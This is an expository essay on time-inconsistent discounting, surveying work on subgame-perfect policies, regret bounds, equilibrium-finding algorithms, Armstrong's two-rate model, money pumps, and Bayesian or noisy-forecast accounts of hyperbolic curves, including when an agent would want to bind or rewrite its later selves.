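The same agent can have several subgame-perfect policies, and they may differ in value. One example is the agent from the first section that counts only the present step and the next. If it is naive, it never collects its one reward, which is worth t/(t+1) at step t.

A sophisticated self must consider what the next self will do. If the next self will collect, the present self should wait, because the reward will be a little larger. If the next self will wait, the present self should collect, because waiting would bring it no reward within its horizon. Each self therefore collects exactly when the next one would not. Two policies fit this pattern, one that collects at odd steps and one that collects at even steps. The time-1 self gets 1/2 from the odd policy and 2/3 from the even one.

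The shortened environments in the existence proof show where the two policies come from. If the environment ends after step n, the last self collects, the one before it waits, and earlier selves keep alternating back to the first step. This gives the odd policy when n is odd and the even policy when n is even, so the sequence of policies π_n does not converge.

The best the time-1 self can get is 2/3, by binding the time-2 self to collect. Binding is worth 1/6 to it if it expects the odd policy, and nothing if it expects the even one. If it is unsure which to expect, binding is worth between zero and 1/6, and without binding it should wait only if it thinks the time-2 self is more than 75% likely to collect. A naive agent would gain the most from binding, 2/3, but it sees no need for it.

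Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the time-1 self can choose between the policies because it moves first, and that it should wait and get the 2/3. But the time-2 self can then make the same argument, since it would rather wait for the 3/4 at step 3 than collect 2/3. If every self picks the policy it likes best from then on, none of them ever collects, and the sophisticated agent does as badly as the naive one.

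Lattimore and Hutter list several open questions, including how selves should choose among multiple equilibria. They see this problem as another reason to build agents with time-consistent discounting. It also gives an existing agent with time-inconsistent discounting a reason to bind its successors, since a bound successor collects at step 2 regardless of what it expects the others to do.

### A limit on the value of binding

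Lattimore and Hutter's limit on regret, the value that the time-1 self loses to naive successors, depends on the gaps between successive discount vectors. They measure each gap by adding up the differences in weight on all the dates still ahead:

Δ_k = Σ_{i > k} |d^k_i − d^{k+1}_i|

They prove that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the time-1 self's regret obeys

regret ≤ ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + ... + Δ_{t−1}

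where ε is any small positive amount, and t is the first date from which no policy could be expected to earn more than ε by the time-1 weights.

The proof bounds each self's regret in terms of the next self's. Whatever happens from date t on can lower the time-1 self's value by at most ε, so we can suppose that the self at date t carries out its own plan. The time-1 self's regret is how much better its plan is than what its successors actually do. Using the time-2 weights instead of the time-1 weights changes this difference by at most Δ_1, because expected rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two courses of action are the same at time 1. By the time-2 weights, the time-2 self's own plan is at least as good as the time-1 plan, so the time-1 self's regret is at most Δ_1 plus the time-2 self's regret. We repeat this step until date t, where the regret is zero. The 2011 version of the theorem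 also included a term for the gap between d^1 and d^t, but the bound holds without it.

We should rescale the vectors before using the bound, because doubling a self's weights changes the gaps but not its choices. For example, if we write geometric discounting with a weight of 1 on the present at every step, each gap Δ_k is 1, even though the agent never disagrees with itself. If we attach the weights to dates instead, as γ^t, all the gaps are zero.

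The bound is close to the actual regret for the Monday agent, which chooses between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. The Monday self gives these days weights of 1/2 and 1/3, and the Tuesday self gives them 1 and 1/2. Halving the Tuesday self's weights gives 1/2 and 1/4, so the two selves then differ only on Wednesday, by 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The largest reward is 30, so the regret can be at most 30/12 = 2.5. The actual regret is 2, and it would be almost 2.5 if the Tuesday reward were just above 15.

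Lattimore and Hutter show that the bound is also nearly exact over long periods. In their example, each self gives no weight to the present step and full weight to nearly every later step before date t. The agent can start a steady income at any step, and the income is slightly larger if it starts later. The present self loses nothing it cares about by waiting one more step, so each self leaves the start to the next. With t = 12 and the example's small parameter set to 0.01, the time-1 self gets nothing when it could have had 9.9, which is close to the bound of 10.02.

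The bound also limits how much the time-1 self would give up for obedient successors, so the incentive is weak if each discount vector is nearly a multiple of the one before and the small differences don't add up over many steps. Only a self or a designer that knows the successors will be naive would make that sacrifice.

The theorem doesn't cover successors who play an equilibrium, because its proof assumes that every self starts on its own best plan. A sophisticated self often doesn't, as when it takes the 4 in the first example. But if the environment ends at a fixed date, working backwards gives the same limit for sophisticated successors. The last self has no regret. Any earlier self could at least take the first action of its best plan, and its regret would then be no more than the largest regret the next self could have, plus the gap between their vectors. This argument needs a last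 self to start from, so it doesn't show whether the limit holds for agents that run forever.

### Searching for an equilibrium

Lattimore and Hutter's existence proof gives no method for finding a subgame-perfect policy. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for agents that discount geometrically at every moment but with a factor that changes over time. It assumes that the factor approaches a limit, and that this limit isn't one of the exceptional values at which the agent is indifferent between policies that differ in value at other discount factors. Under these assumptions, all the selves from some date on share the same best policy, so backward induction can start from that date.

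The calculation can still take a very long time. Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether some subgame-perfect policy begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. By contrast, an algorithm can find the best policy for a constant discount factor in polynomial time.

Other researchers have looked for equilibria with reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. The standard methods rely on Bellman's principle, that the rest of a best plan is still best later on. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) points out that without this principle, the values at different times are no longer related by a simple recursion, and repeated updates may not improve the policy. Its algorithm updates the policy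 backwards from the last step and converges to a subgame-perfect policy in problems with a fixed end. *Reinventing Policy Iteration Under Time Inconsistency* (Lesmana, Su and Pun, 2022) extends the approach to problems without an end and tests it in two small grid worlds.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues (2024) look for policies that depend only on the current state. Their example has two states. In state 2 the agent collects a reward of 17 and returns to state 1. In state 1 it can go straight to state 2 for no reward, or take a reward of 2 and have only an even chance of reaching state 2. The agent discounts quasi-hyperbolically with δ = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

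The present self prefers to take the 2 if all later selves go straight to state 2 (19.0 against 18.9), but prefers to go straight if they all take the 2. So neither rule is an equilibrium, but choosing at random with equal probability is, because both actions are then worth exactly 18. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem guarantees an equilibrium without randomness, but that equilibrium may have to depend on the date or the history as well as the state.

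In the example, the incentive to bind also varies with the strength of the present bias. If a self in state 1 could bind its successors, it would make them all go straight to state 2, and it would then choose whatever suits it best for the present step.

| β | Equilibrium behaviour in state 1 | Value to the present self | Value if it can bind its successors | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
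| 0.3 | Always take the 2 | 10.83 | 12.20 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | Take the 2 half the time | 18.00 | 19.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | Always go straight to state 2 | 26.44 | 26.44 | 0 |

With β = 0.7, the agent's discounting is still time-inconsistent, but the bias is too weak to change any of its choices in this environment, so it has no incentive to rewrite itself.

Eshwar and colleagues developed the first algorithm that searches for such equilibria without a model of the environment. It estimates the value of each action and makes the actions with above-average estimates more likely. They prove that if the algorithm converges, it has found an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it will converge. In a test where the agent managed a small shop's stock, different runs found different equilibria.

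*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) gives conditions under which a search does converge. The search uses policy iteration, which starts with a guess about how later selves will behave, works out each self's best response, and uses these responses as the next guess. Cao and Wang add a small bonus for acting randomly, which makes the responses change smoothly. If the agent discounts the future steeply enough, the guesses converge exponentially fast. They also bound how much any self could gain by departing from the policy reached after a given number of rounds. A smaller bonus distorts the agent's aims less but makes fast convergence harder to guarantee.

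With weak discounting, the search can cycle. In Cao and Wang's example, the agent loses 2 per step in a bad state and can leave it for good at an additional loss of 4. If it expects its later selves to stay, it faces a future loss of about 51, so it leaves. If it expects them to leave at once, the future loss is only about 3, so it stays and lets them leave instead. The algorithm alternates between these two responses forever and never reaches an equilibrium, although one exists in which each self leaves with a probability of about one half.

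Results for continuous time are similar. *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (2026) proves that policy iteration converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium when the objective includes a bonus for randomness, even though a new policy need not be better than the last. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (Guo, Huang and Yu, 2026) uses neither the bonus nor a model of the environment. Its algorithm came close to the known equilibria in two investment problems. In the one with non-exponential discounting, the learned policies varied more between runs than those learned under exponential discounting.

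An agent that can bind its successors doesn't have to find an equilibrium. In the model of Gan and colleagues, it can keep its present discount factor fixed and solve an ordinary problem in polynomial time. A quasi-hyperbolic agent's problem is almost as easy, because it wants all its later selves to maximise the same geometric sum and only has to work out its present action separately. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) develops learning methods for quasi-hyperbolic agents that are bound in this way.

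Binding later selves also requires less self-knowledge than anticipating them. Lattimore and Hutter note that a sophisticated agent must know exactly how each of its later selves will discount. An agent that freezes its discount weights needs to know only its current weights. To decide whether the rewrite is worthwhile, however, it must still estimate what its later selves would do without it.

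## An agent with two discount rates, and which values a rewrite should keep

When an agent has only one kind of reward, freezing its discount weights changes how long it will wait but not what it is waiting for. This is no longer true if the agent has two kinds of reward and discounts them at different rates. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, uses such an agent as a simplified picture of a person. One reward, R^l, stands for long-term goals. The other, R^s, stands for pleasures such as food or drugs, which tempt the person only when they are close. At turn t the agent values its future at

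Σ_{τ ≥ 0} [ (γ_l)^τ · R^l_{t+τ} + (γ_s)^τ · R^s_{t+τ} ]

where τ is the delay and 0 < γ_s < γ_l ≤ 1. It starts both curves afresh at every turn.

With either kind of reward alone, the agent would be consistent, because the passing of time would multiply all the remaining weights by the same number. With both, each kind of reward has its own multiplier. If γ_l is 0.95 and γ_s is 0.5, ten turns multiply the weights on long-term rewards by 1.67 and the weights on short-term rewards by 1,024. No single constant turns the old weights into the new ones, so the agent fails the test for time consistency. Its selves at different times still agree about any choice that involves only one kind of reward, and disagree only about how much of one kind to give up for the other.

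At turn 0, a unit of long-term reward ten turns ahead has a weight of about 0.6, and a unit of short-term reward has a weight of about 0.001. The short-term unit therefore counts for only 0.0016 as much. (Armstrong writes this shrinking ratio as γ_l/γ_s raised to the power τ, which would grow. The fraction should be the other way up.)

Suppose the agent must choose at turn 10 between 10 units of short-term reward and 5 units of long-term reward. The turn-10 self will take the short-term reward. The turn-0 self values the short-term reward at about 0.01 and the long-term reward at 2.99, so it would give up to 2.98 units of reward today to make its later self take the long-term reward.

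### What each remedy destroys

Armstrong considers three ways to make this agent consistent and finds none of them ideal. The most obvious is to freeze the turn-0 weights. At turn 10, the frozen agent will forgo 10 units of short-term reward for anything above 0.016 units of long-term reward. Armstrong says this amounts to forgetting about the short-term reward and almost entirely destroys one of the person's sources of reward. The agent will still accept a short-term reward that requires no sacrifice of long-term reward, but it will hardly ever give up long-term reward to get one. The turn-0 self has little to regret, since 99.9% of the weight it gives to short-term rewards falls on turns 0 to 9.

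The agent could instead discount both rewards at the same rate. If the common rate is 0.95, short-term rewards ten turns away count about 613 times as much as before, and the agent starts to make long-term plans for short-term pleasures. If the common rate is 0.5, the agent stops caring about anything far in the future, including its long-term goals.

| | Long-term reward that matches 10 units of short-term reward, both at turn 10, judged at turn 0 | The same, judged at turn 10 | Long-term reward at turn 10 that matches 1 unit now, judged at turn 0 |
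|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 0.016 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Frozen at turn 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 1.67 |
| Both rates 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 1.67 |
| Both rates 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

Equal rates settle the disagreement in the turn-10 self's favor. For the turn-0 self, a common rate of 0.95 can be worse than no rewrite, because its later selves already give short-term rewards more weight than it would like, and the change raises that weight further whenever the reward is still some turns away.

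In Armstrong's third remedy, a designer looks at what the person does and gets in typical circumstances, then builds a new, consistent reward that leads to roughly the same mix with less waste. How close the match should be depends on how the person sees their pleasures. Someone who sees them as sins will want to freeze the weights and be rid of them. Someone who sees them as indulgences will want slightly fewer than before, and someone who sees them as quirks will want to keep about as many.

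One such reward would discount both kinds at 0.95 and multiply the short-term kind by a fixed number, say 0.3. At any turn, the agent would give up 10 units of short-term reward for more than 3 units of long-term reward on the same date, and all its selves would agree. But none of the original selves would have chosen this trade-off for turn 10. The multiplier also depends on what counts as typical, so two people with the same pair of discount rates could end up with different values because they had faced different temptations. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* reported trying something similar, by including short-term values in their long-term plans, and said that it was helping more and more.

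### Whose weights should count

Vanessa Kosoy replied to Armstrong's post that freezing seems correct by definition. If an agent follows a reward function R and has to design a new agent now, the best design by R's standard is usually one that follows R. Miller and Yampolskiy explained in much the same way why their Monday self can't accept the Tuesday self's choice.

Kosoy's reply predicts well what the agent will do. But if the turn-10 self were the first able to rewrite itself, the same reasoning would lead it to freeze the turn-10 weights. The definition implies that whichever self designs the rewrite will keep its own values, but leaves open whether that self should decide. It also gives no direct guidance to an outsider who chooses a reward function on a person's behalf, because the outsider is not one of that person's selves. This limit is relevant to Armstrong's model, which he presented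 as part of an idea for AI control.

Some philosophers do give the present self a special claim. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, states a principle called Present-Aim Privilege, which says it is rational to favour the goals you have now over goals you don't. Derek Parfit discussed a stronger version in 1984, in which a rational person tries to satisfy only their present desires. Either version supports freezing if the turn-0 weights fully describe what the agent wants. Such weights may not fully describe what a person wants. Podgorski points out that if someone now wants a pleasant life, their present aim includes pleasure at every age, however much their other interests change.

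An older tradition holds that the date of an experience shouldn't matter. Henry Sidgwick wrote that next year's feelings should be as important to him as those of the next minute, if he could be equally sure of them. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, defends this view and takes zero discounting as the standard. For Armstrong's agent, it would mean setting both rates to 1. The turn-0 self would then care fully about pleasures at turn 10, but this is different from giving weight to the turn-10 self's preferences. The turn-10 self is also biased towards its own present, so its weights violate Sidgwick's principle too.

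We could give every self an equal say by adding up the weights that all selves, from turn 0 until a reward arrives, give to that reward. A long-term reward at turn 10 then has a total weight of 8.62 and a short-term one has a total weight of 2.00, so the agent would give up 10 units of short-term reward at that turn for more than 2.3 units of long-term reward. This compromise is consistent, but it oddly gives a long-term reward at turn 10 more than eight times the weight of one at turn 0, because eleven selves count the later reward and only one counts the earlier one.

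The agent could also accept its later selves' impatience, as abramdemski's post describes. This works for an agent with one kind of reward, but Armstrong's agent can't do it completely, because its later selves make three judgements that can't all be satisfied at once. Each later self values long-term and short-term rewards equally when both are immediate, but a one-turn delay reduces a long-term reward to 0.95 of its weight and a short-term reward to half. If the two kinds have equal weight at every date, their weights can't also shrink at different rates from one date to the next, so the agent has to overrule its later selves on at least one of these judgements.

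Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, denies that any self has special authority over another. On this view, rationality treats one person's selves at two times no differently from two people. Hedden's paper applies this to beliefs, but Podgorski discusses it for preferences too. The turn-10 self would then have no rational obligation to carry out the turn-0 plan, and the turn-0 self would have none to respect what the turn-10 self will want. The view also wouldn't make it irrational for the turn-0 self to rewrite the turn-10 self if it could.

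The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes self-control as something like a negotiation between parts of a person. Armstrong notes that the two rewards in his model can be treated as the aims of two subagents, one patient and one greedy. The outcome of their negotiation depends heavily on when it happens. At turn 0, 10 units of reward due at turn 10 are worth less than 0.01 to the greedy subagent, so it would trade them away for a tiny immediate reward. At turn 10, it would want the full 10. A bargain made at turn 0 therefore has much the same result as a freeze, even though both subagents agreed to it.

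Parfit also offered a reason for people to care less about their later selves. Memories, beliefs and character traits connect us to our future selves, and fewer of these connections survive over longer periods. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, shows that this reasoning leads to inconsistent discounting if some connections fade faster than others. Suppose half of a person's connections survive each year with a probability of 0.95 and the other half with a probability of 0.5. After one year, 72.5% of them remain, and after two years 57.6%. If the person's concern is proportional to the connections that remain, the first year of delay reduces it by 27.5% and the second reduces what is left by about 20.5%. A year later, the person has new memories and traits, so that second year of delay now reduces their concern by 27.5%. Armstrong's agent would discount in the same way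 if every good gave it equal amounts of both rewards.

Podgorski doubts that weaker connections should make a later self's pain count for less. In one case, Jekyll needs a painful operation and also has to take a pill that will temporarily change his personality and block his memories. The operation lasts one hour if he has it before taking the pill and two hours if he has it under the pill's effects. It seems clear that he should choose the one-hour operation, even though he has much weaker connections to the self who would suffer the longer one.

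### The money pump

Ahmed objects to inconsistent discounting because other people can exploit it. In his example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday, but on Tuesday she will value it at only 0.2. Someone offers her two trades.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
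| After Monday's trade (20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday) | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade (40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday) | 50 | 50 |

Each trade looks good to Alice when she accepts it, yet she ends up worse off on both days than if she had refused both trades. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, ending with a sure loss.

Ahmed notes that Alice will accept both trades even if she sees them coming. On Monday she knows that she will accept Tuesday's trade whatever she does that day. By Monday's weights, accepting both is worth 90 units of Wednesday's well-being, and accepting only Tuesday's is worth 86. If she could make her Tuesday self refuse, she would end up with 40 and 90, which she values on Monday at 112, so binding that self is worth 22 to her. Once Alice has made the first trade, her Tuesday self would lose only 2 by Tuesday's weights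 if bound.

The exploiter relies on Alice restarting her discount curve each day. Podgorski illustrates this with an agent whose Monday weights match those of Miller and Yampolskiy's agent. On Monday, it will pay a small fee to swap 6 units on Tuesday for 10 on Wednesday. If it resets its curve on Tuesday, it will pay another fee to swap back, but if it still uses its Monday weights, it will keep the 10. The money pump is therefore an argument against resetting a hyperbolic curve, not against the curve itself.

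Many philosophers doubt that the argument shows even this much. Alice's Monday self and Tuesday self each choose correctly by their own weights, and neither makes both trades. According to Podgorski, Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden have suggested that being exploitable is a sign of irrationality only if the agent controls all the relevant choices at a single time. This defends Alice as long as she can't bind herself, but it wouldn't defend an agent that could rewrite its Tuesday self on Monday and didn't. An agent that foresees the trades will do the rewrite.

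An agent could also avoid exploitation by being resolute, which means sticking to its plan even when it later prefers something else. *Money Pump with Foresight* discusses this approach, while *Money-Pump Arguments* lists it among the standard objections to such arguments and tries to rebut it. This dispute doesn't matter for a frozen agent, because its Tuesday self prefers to keep to the plan.

Richard Pettigrew replies, according to Podgorski, that an exploitable agent may have no alternative preferences that all its selves would consider better. If Alice receives only Tuesday's offer, her Tuesday self is glad to accept it, but a frozen self would refuse. Freezing would protect her from the pump, but not every self would welcome it in every situation. This counts against calling Alice irrational, but it doesn't change her incentive on Monday, when she judges a rewrite by Monday's weights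 alone.

Callender adds in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* that exploiting Alice requires knowing when she will change her mind and at what prices, and that we rarely meet people who know this. He also thinks we can't expect people always to match their earlier preferences. Someone who bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years earlier would seem strange rather than rational. But the car buyer's tastes have changed, whereas Alice's discount weights shift on a schedule she already knows. The example is therefore a stronger argument against a rewrite that freezes both tastes and discount weights than against one that freezes only the weights.

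Podgorski sketches a version of the argument that looks for the fault within a single self. Discounting in a certain way today might commit an agent to endorsing the same way of discounting tomorrow, and it might be irrational to endorse a pattern that makes the agent exploitable. But it is hard to say what endorsing means here. It can't mean wanting to discount the same way later because, as Podgorski observes, someone who cares more about today than tomorrow, but equally about tomorrow and every later day, should want to have no bias a year from now.

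## Agents that look hyperbolic but have no reason to rewrite themselves

An agent can start with the same hyperbolic discount curve as Miller and Yampolskiy's agent and still gain nothing from rewriting itself, if the curve reflects its beliefs about the future and it revises those beliefs as time passes.

### An unknown risk of death

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou considered an animal that cares equally about all its future rewards but may die before it collects them. It should weight each reward by its chance of being alive at the time. If its risk of dying per unit of time, called the hazard rate, is a constant λ, it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). An animal that knows λ therefore discounts geometrically. Sozou's animal knows that its hazard rate is constant but not how high it is.

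Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, bring this model into reinforcement learning. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has the density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k). To find its overall chance of surviving to t, we average over the possible hazard rates:

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

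where the integral runs from zero to infinity. This is the hyperbolic formula. The curve flattens because agents with a high hazard rate tend to die early. An agent that lives to day 100 probably has a low one, so it is very likely to live to day 101 too.

An agent that is still alive at time s can use this evidence. Its chance of lasting t longer is the chance of surviving to s + t divided by the chance of surviving to s:

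S(s + t) / S(s) = (1 + ks) / (1 + k(s + t))

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Surviving to time s multiplies the prior density of each hazard rate λ by e^(−λs), which leaves an exponential distribution with the smaller mean k/(1 + ks). If k is 1 per day, the agent's estimate of its hazard rate falls to 1/2 after one day and to 1/10 after nine.

Suppose this agent, with k = 1, can choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it has a 1/2 chance of living to Tuesday and a 1/3 chance of living to Wednesday, so the rewards are worth 8 and 10 and it prefers to wait. On Tuesday, if it is alive, it can have the 16 for certain, and its chance of living to Wednesday is 2/3. The rewards are then worth 16 and 20, so it still prefers to wait.

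These are the frozen weights from Miller and Yampolskiy's example, multiplied by a constant. The Bayesian agent gets them without rewriting itself. Whatever it believes about the hazard, at time s it gives a date τ the weight S(τ)/S(s). This is its original weight S(τ) divided by a number that doesn't depend on τ, so the agent passes Lattimore and Hutter's test.

Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a more general result for agents that may die and are also impatient. A Bayesian agent of this kind keeps to its original plan if and only if its impatience, apart from the risk of death, is geometric, whatever form that risk takes. If an agent faces an unknown hazard and also has a hyperbolic impatience that it restarts every day, only the impatience gives it a reason to rewrite itself.

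In one of Halevy's examples, the risk is a worthless promise rather than death, and nobody can tell in advance which promises are good. Suppose one promise in ten is worthless and the agent is otherwise perfectly patient. It prefers 100 dollars today to a promise of 110 tomorrow, which is worth 99. It also prefers a promise of 110 in 31 days to a promise of 100 in 30 days, because both carry the same risk. To an observer, this looks like quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.9. But if the 100 dollars is there on day 30, the agent concludes that the promise was good, values the 110 at 110, and waits as planned.

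A Bayesian agent may also change its behaviour over time without disagreeing with its earlier self. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, simulate a person who can spend or invest their income and faces an unknown risk of losing everything. The person spends at first, then starts to invest after going long enough without a loss to think the risk is low. Schultheis and colleagues call this a preference reversal, but the person's plan included the switch from the start, so the person has no reason to prevent it.

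Binding can even harm such an agent. Suppose the agent with k = 1 will learn its exact hazard rate on Tuesday. It should then wait for the 30 if the rate is below about 0.63, and otherwise take the 16. On Monday, the option to decide later is worth 10.76, while a binding commitment to wait is worth only 10. Freezing the weights would have the same drawback, because the agent would ignore what it learned on Tuesday. Bayesian updating and freezing agree only if survival is the agent's only evidence about the risk.

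### Copying the curve without the updating

A designer who wants an agent to be cautious about unknown hazards might give it the discount weights 1/(1 + kt) and have it apply them afresh at every step. The agent then ignores what its survival implies about the hazard. Ignoring this evidence would be correct only if the agent already knew the hazard rate, but then its weights should be geometric.

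Fedus and colleagues show that a policy has the same value at the start of an episode whether we discount its rewards hyperbolically in a safe environment or leave them undiscounted and expose the agent to a hazard drawn at random when the episode begins. An agent that survives should become more optimistic about the hazard as the episode goes on, but the values that Fedus and colleagues compute apply the same hyperbolic curve from every state.

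This makes no difference in their first test environment, Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which path to take at the start. It then follows that path to the end unless it dies. Path number i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. With k = 0.05, the fifth path is worth 5/(1 + 0.05 × 25), about 2.22.

The problem appears when we add a second decision. Suppose that after 20 steps on the fifth path, the agent can leave with a reward of 4.2. At the start, leaving there is worth 4.2/2 = 2.1 and continuing is worth 2.22, so the agent plans to continue. After 20 steps, a Bayesian agent estimates an 89% chance of surviving the last five, values continuing at 4.44, and continues. An agent that restarts its discount curve estimates an 80% chance, values continuing at 4, and leaves. At the start, this second agent would give up as much as 0.12 in discounted reward to prevent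 itself from leaving, although it would have no such motive under the hazard model that justified its curve. Carrying the step count forward or updating the hazard estimate would remove the conflict.

Fedus and colleagues also tested an agent that acts on hyperbolic values at every step of Atari games. It beat a strong baseline in 14 of 19 games, but an agent that learned the same set of values and acted on geometric ones did about equally well. The improvement came from learning over several horizons at once, and restarting the hyperbolic curve at each step had no clear effect on scores.

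### Reversals without a wish to commit

Sozou's model explains why an agent might have a hyperbolic curve on any given day, but not why it would give in to temptation. Dasgupta and Maskin make this objection in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, using the example of a person who decides in February to do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April instead of an eight-hour one on 15 April, and then puts it off as April approaches. They argue that Sozou's agent would instead become more determined not to postpone. That claim is slightly too strong, because the relative weights of two fixed dates don't change as the agent survives. In the Monday example, the 30 is worth 1.25 times as much as the 16 on both days. But they are right that the model doesn't produce the reversal.

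Dasgupta and Maskin derive the preference reversal from uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are the bigger meal but will probably ripen later, and either crop might ripen early. At first the bird watches the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As days pass without ripe fruit, the chance of an early meal shrinks, and this lowers the value of waiting for the blackberries more because they are the bigger meal. The bird may then switch to the raspberries. It gains by switching, so it would not want to commit to the blackberries in advance.

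If evolution builds this switch into the bird as an urge, the urge can mislead the bird where rewards never come early. Laboratory pigeons were in such a setting. Many that first chose the larger, later meal changed to the smaller one when they could. After repeated trials, a large share of these birds learned to peck a key that disabled the option to change. The urge suited one kind of uncertainty but, like the designer's copied curve, produced a real conflict between selves where that uncertainty was absent.

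*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes an agent that has no time preference and faces no risk of death, but estimates distant rewards less accurately than near ones. When it imagines a future reward, it gets an estimate equal to the true value plus a random error. It knows these estimates are noisy, so it moves each one towards the average value of rewards of that kind.

How far it should move the estimate depends on the amount of noise. Suppose rewards of this kind have a mean of zero and a variance of σ_u², and the errors at distance t have a variance of σ_t². The agent's best forecast is its estimate multiplied by

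D(t) = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_t²)

If each day of delay adds an independent error with variance σ_ε², then σ_t² = σ_ε²·t and D(t) = 1/(1 + at), where a = σ_ε²/σ_u². Since the errors average zero, the average forecast of a reward is its true value multiplied by this hyperbolic weight.

Let a = 1 and let the true rewards be 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. The average forecasts on Monday are 8 and 10. On Tuesday the agent sees the 16 exactly, while its average forecast for the 30 is 15. The averages therefore reverse just as they do for Miller and Yampolskiy's agent. Individual choices vary because of the noise. If σ_u is 20, the agent picks the 16 about 44% of the time on Monday and 54% of the time on Tuesday. (Gabaix and Laibson write that all agents would choose the early reward once it is immediate, but their formula implies only that most would.)

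We can predict the shift because we know the true rewards, which the agent doesn't. Its Monday forecast is already its best guess of its Tuesday forecast, so it has no reason to expect a change in one direction rather than the other. It also knows that its Tuesday forecast will be more accurate, so it would rather leave the decision to its Tuesday self than commit to one on Monday.

Miller and Yampolskiy's rewrite would make this agent's decisions worse. It would keep Wednesday's weight at 2/3 of Tuesday's, but an agent that sees Tuesday's reward exactly and Wednesday's through one day of noise should use 1/2. The rewritten agent would wait in this case and get the 30, but it would give its noisy forecasts too much weight across the range of rewards it might meet.

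The agent has a reason to improve its forecasting, but not to change its utility function, because better foresight would help it choose the larger reward. If the variance of its errors halves, a falls to 0.5. The average forecasts for the smaller and larger rewards are then 10.7 and 15 on Monday, and 16 and 20 on Tuesday, so the averages favour waiting on both days. The reversal in the averages disappears whenever a is below 0.875. With perfect foresight, a is zero and the agent always chooses the larger reward.

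### What an observer can learn from choices

| Agent | Average values of the 16 and the 30 on Monday | The same on Tuesday | What binding the Tuesday self is worth on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts its curve and foresees this | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 | 2 |
| Restarts its curve and is naive | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 | 2, but it sees no need |
| Updates on its survival | 8 and 10 | 16 and 20 | 0, or less if it expects news |
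| Forecasts with noise | 8 and 10 | 16 and 15 | Less than 0 |

Choices made on a single day can't distinguish these agents from time-inconsistent ones. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a discount function to the noisy forecaster's choices and recovers the curve 1/(1 + at) exactly, although the forecaster doesn't discount. Experiments often rely on such single-day choices. In 2005, all the studies of diminishing impatience that Halevy knew of had asked people to choose at only one time.

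Asking the same people again later distinguishes those who restart their discount curve from those who update. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran experiments of this kind and found that at least half of the subjects were time-consistent. But people may learn something between the two dates. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove that changed choices then rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Their result applies to single-peaked preferences, where options become less attractive the further they are from a favourite. Researchers rarely observe such a consistent reversal. The noisy forecaster in the example goes from 44% to 54%, which is far from always reversing.

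An agent that pays to restrict its own later choices gives stronger evidence of time inconsistency, since neither the Bayesian agent nor the noisy forecaster would do so for the reasons described here. A refusal to pay is less informative, because the agent could be time-consistent or unaware of its own inconsistency. Gabaix and Laibson note that most experiments find only a weak preference for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it, which fits their forecaster and a naive hyperbolic discounter equally well.

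The observer's task is harder if the rewards are unknown. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask how much we can infer about an agent's rewards from unlimited data on its behaviour. In their example, a hyperbolic agent gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 the step after that. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive agent therefore buys the membership but doesn't exercise, while a sophisticated one never buys it.

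Different rewards could also explain the naive agent's behaviour. Suppose buying a membership is itself worth 1, exercising costs 1, and there is no later benefit. A naive hyperbolic agent with these rewards assigns the same values to its options at both decisions as before, so it behaves identically, even if it sometimes chooses at random. A geometric agent with these rewards would also buy the membership and go home. Only an agent that fails to carry out its plan to exercise has a reason to rewrite itself, and we can't tell from these choices whether we are watching that agent or one that likes memberships and never meant to exercise.

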